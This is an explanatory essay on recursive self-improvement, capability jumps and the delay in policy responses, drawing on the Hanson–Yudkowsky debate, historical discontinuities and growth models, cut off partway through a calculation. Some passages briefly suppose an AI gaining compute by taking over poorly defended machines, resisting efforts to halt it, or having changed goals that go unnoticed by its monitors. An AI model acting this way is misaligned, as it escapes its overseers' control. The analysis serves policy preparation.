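# Recursive self-improvement and sudden jumps in AI capability: the evidence, and how policy could prepare in advance

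## What recursive self-improvement is, and why response delay matters

Recursive self-improvement is a process where an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then helps build an even better one, and so on. The idea dates from the 1960s and was mainly a topic in philosophy and futurism for most of its history. Conitzer observes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that AI companies are now starting to pursue it, while many of the people involved ask whether anyone should.

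If recursive self-improvement works well, AI progress could speed up sharply, and systems would keep improving while governments and companies respond. How much the systems improve in that time depends on the speed of progress and on the response delay, which is the time from a change in AI capability until a policy response takes effect.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developers produce it in a training run, a computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on large amounts of data. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), such runs can take three months or more. Compute is the computing power that developers need to train and run models and to test research ideas. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a programming environment, to work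 through a task in many steps with little supervision.

Agents have made the old idea practical. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) describes how work has changed at the company, which makes the Claude models. A few years ago, its staff copied snippets of code from a chatbot. Now agents write and run code, and delegate hours of work to other agents.

### Good's argument

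The mathematician I. J. Good set out the core argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations omit this condition, though Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) includes it.

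*The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, spells out a step that this argument leaves implicit. Suppose people design a machine more intelligent than themselves. That machine is better at design than they are, so it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. That includes the machine itself, so it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to whatever it designs. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

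Chalmers lists the argument's assumptions. It assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, and that nothing, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention, stops the machines from using their abilities. A law that halted the process would count as deliberate prevention, so the argument is compatible with effective policy.

Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. In a speed explosion, computers design faster computers, which shortens the next design cycle. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Physical limits would end the series well before that. Either explosion could happen without the other, though they would reinforce each other.

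The argument leaves the timing open. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Chalmers thought a few years was a reasonable guess for the step from slightly superhuman AI to AI far beyond any human, but he cautiously allowed decades. Ordinary politics has time to respond if the loop takes decades, but not if it takes months. Much therefore depends on the generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes, from one AI system to the better one it helps build. Much also depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*. In the standard model of fully automated AI research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

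### How much of the work must AI do?

People who use the term "recursive self-improvement" disagree about how much human work it allows. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it very broadly. Ord's definition applies whether humans do almost all of the work or none, and whether the AI system edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. It also applies whether capabilities explode, grow faster by some multiple, or improve only briefly before the gains taper off. By this definition, the process began years ago. Ord's early examples include a 2022 project in which AI found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a central operation in training.

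Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". It reports that the main gap is judgement. In mid-2026, Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it was much weaker at choosing goals.

So, given the same facts, one company can truthfully say that recursive self-improvement is under way and another that it has not happened. It is clearest to use the term for the broad process, and to say "the strict sense" when no human work remains in the loop. The broad process involves some degree of AI research automation, which is the share of AI development work that AI systems do themselves.

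However, a rising share is weak evidence of a loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that more AI participation does not by itself show a sustained process, because the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly requires gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce its successor. For example, a company's agents could write all its routine code while its new models were no better at research than the old ones. Its work might go faster, but the speed-up would not compound.

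A self-improvement loop can be strong even with people in it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the whole research organisation as the system that improves, including its models, staff, and procedures for training and testing successors. If people evaluate and adopt AI contributions efficiently, capability gains can still feed back into research. This view seems more useful for policy, since a government that waited for full automation could miss most of the acceleration.

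It also partly answers the critic Eryk Salvaggio, who asks in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) what the "self" in the phrase refers to. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word only to mean that AI research improves AI research, which implies nothing about a mind or an identity. Salvaggio also complains that a speculative idea serves the AI boom and the companies selling it. That complaint is harder to dismiss, because companies do have a commercial interest in the forecast, which is a reason to want evidence from outside them.

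The loop could lead to an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues, a group of academics and company researchers that includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, define this as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, but better chips require factories that take years to build.

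### Faster progress, accelerating progress and jumps

"Speeding up" can describe several different patterns of AI progress. The table gives the total improvement under four hypothetical patterns, where one unit is the amount AI improves in a year at today's pace.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace continues | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Faster but steady: twice today's pace | 2 | 4 | 6 |
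| Accelerating: the pace doubles every year | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| A capability jump: two extra units in year 2, then the old pace | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A capability jump, or discontinuity, is a gain that puts capability far above the earlier trend. In the table, the earlier trend would have reached 2 at the end of the second year, but both the jump and steady doubling reach 4. Someone who saw only that year's systems could not tell which had happened. Afterward, steady doubling keeps pulling away from the old trend, while the jump leaves capability two years ahead of it.

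Of the three histories, the accelerating one looks the least alarming for two years, then overtakes the others. Growth models of AI research include other kinds of acceleration, some far steeper than a yearly doubling.

Steady progress in this sense can still mean exponential growth in some raw quantity. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic cites time horizons doubling every seven months in earlier years and roughly every four months more recently. Growth was exponential in both periods, but about 1.75 times as fast in the second.

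People outside a company may see a jump where people inside saw a smooth rise, because companies often use AI systems for their own work before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. This is called internal deployment. Suppose a company's best internal system improves by one point a month and the company releases a model every six months. Outsiders see a gain of six points at each release. If the internal pace triples just after a release, staff see gains of three points a month, while outsiders see nothing for six months and then a gain of eighteen points. Longer gaps between releases would make the jump larger.

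Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders being able to see it, since companies use the relevant systems internally first. Anthropic's charts mark internal access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, separately from the model itself. Ord warns that with larger jumps in capability per release, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that systems of intermediate power would have done.

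Mythos Preview also shows how hard it is to interpret a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forum analysis, used a score that combines many AI tests to estimate that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. It also raised the question of whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

Statisticians would call the second possibility a regime change, a point after which past trends no longer predict the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* shows how to test for one. Its simplest model is a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, in which the score *y* rises by the same amount *b* in each unit of time *t*. Another model allows one breakpoint, a date at which the slope changes. The breakpoint model always fits past data at least as well because it has more adjustable numbers, so the analysis uses a criterion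 that penalizes each extra number and selects the breakpoint model only if its better fit outweighs the penalty. Other candidate models curve upward without a break.

Such a test needs data from after the change. If a score normally rises one point a month and each measurement could be off by three points, a doubling of the pace takes about three months to stand out from the error. It takes longer if there are few new models to measure.

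### Response delay

Waiting for a trend to become visible is one part of the response delay. Someone has to detect the change and persuade others that it is real. A company or government then has to choose a response and carry it out, for example by passing a law or issuing an order. Finally, the measure has to change what happens in data centres and laboratories, which may require inspectors, equipment or the cooperation of other countries.

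It can take months just to notice that an AI system has crossed a threshold, meaning a measured level of capability or speed at which some planned action is due. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review came sixteen weeks after 15 July, even though METR had unusually deep access. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that the company now develops AI about twice as fast as a year ago. If so, it made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it would previously have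 made in about seven months.

The same arithmetic applies to the whole delay. Progress during the delay equals speed times delay:

| Speed of AI progress | Progress during an 18-month response | Progress during a 60-day response |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 1.5 years' worth | 2 months' worth |
| 2 times today's pace | 3 years' worth | 4 months' worth |
| 10 times today's pace | 15 years' worth | 1.6 years' worth |

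The figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody knows whether progress will reach ten times today's pace, or how long a given government would take to respond. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, described a threefold speed-up as one in which every year brings as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. Chan and colleagues calculate that at ten times today's pace, what is now a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks.

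The multiplication assumes a constant speed. If progress accelerates during the delay, the delay should be multiplied by the average speed. A pace that rises evenly from today's level to ten times that level over 18 months averages 5.5 times today's pace, which gives a little over eight years' worth of progress at today's pace. A response designed for the systems of the first month would then be applied to very different ones.

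Policy can reduce either factor. Pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities grow without a general halt, lowers the speed. Preparation shortens the delay. Suppose a response takes 18 months, six of them spent deciding what to do. A pre-commitment, which is a decision made in advance to take a specific action if a specific condition is met, could remove most of those six months. If progress were ten times faster than today, that would save up to five years' worth of progress at today's pace. A pre-commitment would not shorten the time it takes to notice a problem, because someone must still measure the condition before it can trigger the action.

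Some delays are hard to shorten. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence would not let a country hold elections sooner than its constitution allows. Chan and colleagues expect the problem to vary by field. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI could speed up both. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time, however quickly AI designs them. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare them in advance and activate them as evidence arrives.

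## Arguments for and against a sudden jump

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. They called this "foom". Others call it a fast or hard takeoff, where takeoff means the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Neither had much evidence from AI itself, so they drew on evolution, economic history and physics. Many of their arguments still apply, although Yudkowsky mostly had in mind a program rewriting its own source code, whereas today agents and staff together train a successor.

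### Reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky mainly argues that self-improving AI would differ from every earlier kind of progress. Evolution produced better brains, but those brains barely changed how evolution works. People then built better tools, but their brains stayed much the same. An AI system that designs better AI systems would also improve the ability to design them.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on bonds. If an investor spends the interest, the total earned after *t* years is *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly return. If the investor reinvests it, the yearly gain is proportional to the accumulated sum, *dy/dt* = *my*, and the sum grows as *e*^(*mt*). At 7% a year for fifty years, an investor who spends the interest receives 3.5 times the original sum, while one who reinvests it ends up with 33 times the original sum.

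Yudkowsky concluded that such a loop should either peter out, as improvements fail to yield further improvements, or run away. He argued that a gentle rise would require a suspiciously exact law of diminishing returns. A reader correctly objected in the post's comments that the equation does not support this, since *m* can take any value and no line separates slow exponential growth from fast. The doubling time never changes under that equation, so a runaway would require each gain in ability to raise the growth rate itself. Whether it would depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which researchers try to estimate using growth models of AI research.

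Yudkowsky also argued that only a small part of the range of possible speeds would feel gradual to people. This would be persuasive if nothing tied AI to human timescales, but another reader pointed out that people do all the early work of improving AI, and that for some time afterward AI would still rely on the human economy for parts.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated the question using a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. At *k* = 0.99, one neutron leads to about 100 in total, and at 0.999 to about 1,000. If *k* is above 1, the number of neutrons keeps growing.

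On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of such a pile. After each early pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After one more pull of twelve inches, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team stopped the reaction 28 minutes later. The pile's *k* was 1.0006, and the level grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If all the neutrons had emerged immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

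As in the example, a small change in the efficiency of an AI improvement loop can determine whether the process fades or grows. Loops with the same *k* can also run at very different speeds, depending on how long each round takes. A loop just above the critical point would still be slow if every round needed a training run of several months.

Yudkowsky did not intend the pile as an argument by analogy, and the two processes differ in important ways. Uranium atoms stay about equally easy to split, while researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so *k* for AI could fall as self-improvement continues. On the other hand, an AI system that ran short of one resource could look for another, whereas a pile of uranium, as Yudkowsky notes, does not try to push the rod back out.

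The possible outcomes range from a quick fizzle to an explosion. If *w* units of work on self-improvement yield only log(*w*) units of new work, an AI system that invests 1,000 units gets back about 6.91. If it reinvests those too, it still gets back about 6.91, so the loop fizzles almost at once. With *k* slightly above 1, AI would gradually raise economic growth. Yudkowsky associates this gradualist view with Hanson, who still expected enormous change, having predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. If *k* were well above 1 and the system could reinvest without waiting for new chip factories, the result would be an explosion.

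### Many small advances

Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools and keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe the plan. Hanson asked why a small AI project that made the same promise should be more believable.

The closest real case Hanson knew was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, long before most people understood their value. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its inventions had not made it radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually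 build up across a large community of makers and users. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he takes a similar view of intelligence, describing that of insects as largely the ability to do many small things robustly in complicated surroundings.

Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure partly to weak "recursivity", meaning that the team's output did not quickly become an input to its next round of work. A better text editor saves an engineer some time but does not make the engineer smarter.

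Hanson also checked Yudkowsky's theory against history. Yudkowsky had suggested that progress speeds up when something changes the process of improvement itself, as sexual reproduction changed evolution and science changed human thought. Hanson replied that the great accelerations do not fit this pattern. Few early farmers could write, for instance, and writing did little for farming. Yudkowsky objected that population and output are poor measures of how fast designs improve. A wolf that hunts better but needs more food might replace the older kind while the total number of wolves falls. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves few historical tests that the theory could fail.

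Hanson argued that an AI system that can change its own design won't necessarily be good at choosing useful changes, and that point has held up well. Anthropic similarly found that Claude is better at carrying out experiments than at choosing goals.

Much of the 2008 dispute was about whether gains would stay within a single project. Yudkowsky expected them to, because the AI programs of the time had such different designs that they could not exchange what they had learned. Most leading language models now share a basic design, and a training technique that works for one company often works for another. This favours Hanson's view of how advances spread, but several companies could still speed up together, which would leave governments no more time to respond than if one company had done so alone.

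Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) puts the probability of a foom that ends badly for humanity at much less than 1%. Few technologies advance in very large lumps, improve abilities broadly, or are kept secret by one project for long, and even fewer do all three. But Hanson's scenario also requires that the AI's goals change radically and that owners who test and monitor it fail to notice. A capability jump requires much less, so the figure is not an estimate of how likely one is.

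### A missing component

Capability could also jump without any self-improvement, if a system lacked one component and developers then supplied it. Yudkowsky compares this to a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. The main evidence comes from human evolution. *Hard Takeoff* puts the DNA shared by humans and chimpanzees at about 95%. Their brains have similar anatomy, though the human brain is roughly four times as large. Yet only humans build cities and spacecraft, so a modest biological change seems to have produced a huge change in what the species could do.

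Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion. Humans and chimpanzees diverged long enough ago that many adaptations could have added up, without any single one being decisive. AI designed by people may also develop quite differently from anything that evolved.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered another explanation in 2018. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it is unsurprising that they are bad at it. When selection began to favour related skills, those skills improved quickly. AI developers, in contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. If some component added a great deal, they would want it early, even in a crude form. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument" and says it has received too little scrutiny for such an influential argument. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that,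 whatever evolution was selecting for, it found a small change that produced a very general ability, so such changes must exist.

These positions are compatible. Human evolution suggests that a sharp step is possible, and Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect developers to find partial versions of it first. His argument is weaker for a component that is of little use until it works well, and research judgement might be one. A system that is slightly worse than its human colleagues at choosing promising experiments may save them no time, because they will overrule it. A small further improvement could let them stop checking its choices.

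### Idle computing power

Another possible cause of a jump is a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that existing methods cannot use well but a new method could. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer chip carries out billions of steps per second, while a neuron fires about 100 times per second at best. If someone discovered how to make computers think, advanced thought might suddenly run at computer speed. Yudkowsky also imagined a slowly improving AI system that gained far more computing power by renting it or by taking over poorly defended machines. Every later improvement would then run on the larger stock, which could push the self-improvement loop past its critical point.

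*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, likewise notes that a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. A participant in the discussion objected that developers should already have used the spare resources while the AI was below human level. Events since then support this objection, as AI companies now buy enormous quantities of chips and keep them busy, so there is no large idle stock for the first method that works to use.

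A weaker form of the argument still holds. If a new algorithm needs a tenth of the compute for the same result, a company's existing chips become as useful as ten times as many, and this can happen within days. How much that would speed up research depends on the returns to compute. Yudkowsky cautiously guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make an AI system improve things ten times faster. Under that fourth-root law, a tenfold gain in efficiency would speed up research by a factor of only about 1.8. Under a square-root law, the factor would be about 3.2. A company could also move chips from serving customers to research, which would help it more than an outsider might expect from its total stock of chips.

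### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano also gave a more general argument against a jump in his 2018 essay. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI system, someone can probably build one that is slightly worse. The worse system would still be very valuable, so investors would pay for it, people would use it, and it would change the world before the more powerful one arrived.

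*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even a slow takeoff would change the world faster than any living person has experienced. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

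*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple calculation to show how abrupt such a takeoff could feel. Suppose that AI can replace human work completely, that human output stays constant, and that AI output triples every year until it equals human output and then triples once more. Over the last five years, the economy grows by about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100%. This counts as slow because the economy roughly doubles over the first four years before doubling again in the fifth. A government looking at the economy after the first two of those years would have seen little out of the ordinary.

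Yudkowsky's main objection is that precursors can exist without having a proportionate effect. An hour before Fermi's pile became critical, it was almost critical but produced almost no power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as their successful aeroplane. If usefulness depends on passing a threshold, a system with 95% of the components may have far less than 95% of the impact.

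The objection shows that Christiano's conclusion does not follow from the existence of precursors alone. But AI research may not have one sharp threshold of this kind. Agents that cannot run a research programme can still write code, and companies already pay for that, so the slightly worse version is already in use, at least in software work.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, are sceptical of sudden change for a different reason. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they class as normal technologies even though both transformed society. In a talk of the same title, Narayanan distinguishes a new method (such as a language model), the products built on it (such as an AI code editor), their early adoption, and the longer process in which people adapt to them. Each stage takes time. Factories needed decades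 to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor maintain in their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their case holds even if AI systems improve themselves, so it does not depend on slow progress in the laboratory. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives companies and governments many opportunities to intervene. They therefore favour resilience, the ability to cope with a range of surprises. They warn that drastic interventions would make things "much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

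This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and factories, but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research as soon as they trust it. Their staff are expert users, the work is mostly digital, and few outside rules apply to it. Using a model for this research is also a form of deployment, and probably the fastest.

Slow adoption also undermines Christiano's expectation that weaker AI systems will transform the economy, and so alert everyone, before stronger ones arrive. If hospitals and factories take ten years to adopt a system that AI companies adopt in a week, the economy may look nearly normal while research accelerates. Yudkowsky expected something like this, because he thought regulation and bureaucracy would keep AI from showing up in the growth figures until very late. Narayanan and Kapoor could respond that AI does little harm if hardly anyone uses it.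 That depends on how dangerous a system can be inside the company that built it, and on how quickly people outside could misuse it after release.

### How steady automation can end in a surge

Sudden acceleration does not require a sudden invention. The computer architect Gene Amdahl is known for a formula, now called Amdahl's law, for how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it speeds up:

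speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original working time spent on tasks that become faster, and *s* is how many times faster those tasks become. For example, a research project might take people 100 weeks, and AI might do its share of the work 100 times faster.

| Share automated | Weeks of human work left | Weeks of AI work | Total weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
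| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 9 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.999 | 1.1 | 91 |

When AI does half of the work, the human half limits the project's speed, so making the AI infinitely fast would raise the speed-up only from 1.98 to 2. Once AI does nearly everything, automating each remaining human task speeds up the project a great deal. Going from 90% to 99% automation removes only nine of the original hundred weeks of human work, but it makes the project more than five times faster.

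If the automated share of research rises by ten percentage points a year, research is twice as fast after five years and nine times as fast after nine. In the tenth year, when AI takes over the last tenth of the work, research goes from nine times as fast to 100 times as fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an account of researcher Tom Davidson's work, describes the same pattern, in which early systems shorten the path to full automation only slightly and later ones greatly.

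The surge depends on the last tasks being as easy to automate as the earlier ones. If they are harder, and the share left to humans only halves each year, the speed-up is about 2 times after one year, 3.9 after two, 7.5 after three and 14 after four. That growth is very fast, but it has no sudden surge. Hanson's view of innovation would suggest a long tail of awkward tasks, whereas finding a missing component would let AI do many of them at once.

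The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the writer Derek Thompson, makes the common sceptical point that AI cannot perform a single job from 2022 from end to end. That could be true whether AI does 10% of a job or 99% of it, but by the same arithmetic, a surge is far off only in the first case.

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed, which is rarely true in practice, so it can overstate or understate the speed-up. The project with 90% automation lasts 10.9 weeks. If people need ten extra weeks to check the AI's work, it lasts 20.9 weeks, and the speed-up drops from 9 to about 5. But researchers can also reorganise their work around what AI does quickly. If they replace five of the ten remaining human weeks with a brute-force search that would have taken a person fifty weeks, the AI does the search in half a week, the project lasts 6.4 weeks, and the speed-up rises from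 9 to about 16.

Faster research work also does not necessarily lead to equally faster progress. Experiments need compute and time however quickly AI writes the code for them, and discoveries may become harder to find.

### Jumps in past technologies

The arguments so far concern mechanisms, but another approach is to ask how often technologies have jumped in the past. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a study of 38 trends by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical evidence relevant to AI. The trends include the height of the tallest structures, the size of ships, the power of explosives and the performance of chess programs.

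The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. They fitted a straight line or exponential curve to past records and calculated how long that trend would have taken to reach the new one. If a record had been rising by one metre per decade and a new structure beat it by fifteen metres, the jump would be worth about 150 years. They called a jump large if it exceeded a century, and robust if Grace judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

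Ten events were robust jumps worth more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Another five events were robust jumps worth between ten and a hundred years.

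Several of the large jumps involved a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners. The jump from intercontinental missiles was similar, and Grace notes that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted it. Trends in particular features of products, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps of any kind, compared with 0.7 for trends in other measures.

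Large robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of each trend and accounted for about 14% of all progress. That rate implies roughly a 1% chance per decade of a jump in any single measure. The true rate for an arbitrary technology is probably lower, because AI Impacts had offered a bounty for suggestions and selected trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But AI has many measures, and if a hundred of them were independent and jumped at this rate, about one would jump each decade. A jump on a single benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of a general change than a jump on a score that combines many benchmarks.

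The two AI trends in the study contained no jump of ten years or more, the study's threshold for a substantial one. There were smaller jumps. Chess programs were once four years ahead of their trend, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current era of AI, was a few years ahead of its own. A three-year jump would still matter greatly to a government that needs 18 months to respond.

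The size of a jump also depends on which trend the researcher expects. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But warship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and if other ships followed the same curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. An acceleration in AI could look like a jump to anyone who had extrapolated at a constant rate.

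The base rate cannot settle the argument about reinvestment, because none of the 38 technologies did a large share of the work of improving itself. The data are more informative about what tends to follow a jump. Of the 20 or so trends with a jump of any size, 14 also had a sharp change in their rate of progress at the same time as a jump. Grace infers that, after seeing a jump, people should expect a higher chance of further fast progress, but warns that this quick observation needs checking. The *Great Eastern* was an exception, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. A faster pace can also stop abruptly. After the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders more than doubled the record height within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Still, if the pattern holds for AI, it is a reason to take seriously the possibility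 that a gain like that of Claude Mythos Preview marks the start of a faster trend.

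## Growth models of self-improving AI research

Better AI systems enlarge the workforce that improves AI, but improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Researchers use growth models to estimate the strength of these two opposing effects and whether progress would keep accelerating. Most of these models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth.

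### The standard model

The model follows software quality, *A*, which measures how well algorithms, data and training methods use a given amount of compute. Suppose *A* is 1 for the models of 2024. If the models of 2025 need a third as much training compute to perform equally well, *A* is 3 for 2025. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, software quality grows as

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

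where *dA/dt* is the speed of improvement and *E* is the amount of research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up software progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve software twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they improve it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

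growth rate = *E*^λ / *A*^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers is constant, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles. To keep growth steady, research labour has to increase enough to offset this. Under steady growth, software quality doubles λ/β times each time research labour doubles. The ratio λ/β is called *r*, the returns to research effort.

In most fields, research labour grows slowly because people have to be born, educated and hired. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research effort has risen while research productivity has fallen across a range of industries, products and firms. This implies that β is above zero, so growth would keep slowing if the research staff stayed the same size. It does not rule out an intelligence explosion because, as *From Grind to Grasp* points out, progress can still speed up if research capacity grows faster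 than the difficulty of research.

Automation could make that capacity grow very quickly. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and an improvement halves the compute needed to run each one. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is therefore proportional to software quality, *E* = *kA*, and the equation becomes

*dA/dt* = *cA*^(1+λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. The growth rate is now *cA*^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, so that *r* is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential at a steady rate. If *r* is below 1, growth slows down as software improves.

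Here *r* always means λ/β, while Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities equal 1 at the point where acceleration begins, but they generally differ elsewhere. For example, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

In the model, AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter. If *A* stands for training efficiency instead, an improvement yields a more capable system from the same compute. The equation then holds only if capability gains increase the effective number of researchers in direct proportion, and nobody knows whether they do.

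### Estimates of *r*

Under steady growth, *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from past data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the two rates and concludes that the quality of AI software has probably grown faster, which would put *r* above 1.

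Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% credible interval (the range that should contain the true value with 90% probability) was 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, and both include values at which progress would fade.

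Papers are a poor measure of what happens inside companies, so Ho and Whitfill also used data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year. These figures imply an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

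### The 17-month example

Chan and colleagues calculate what the estimates based on papers would imply for the pace of progress. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate rises in proportion to *A*^0.39. Each time software quality doubles, growth becomes 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

The example assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress now takes to double training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take

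4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

The same assumptions imply that after *t* months the pace is about 1/(1 − *t*/19) times the starting pace:

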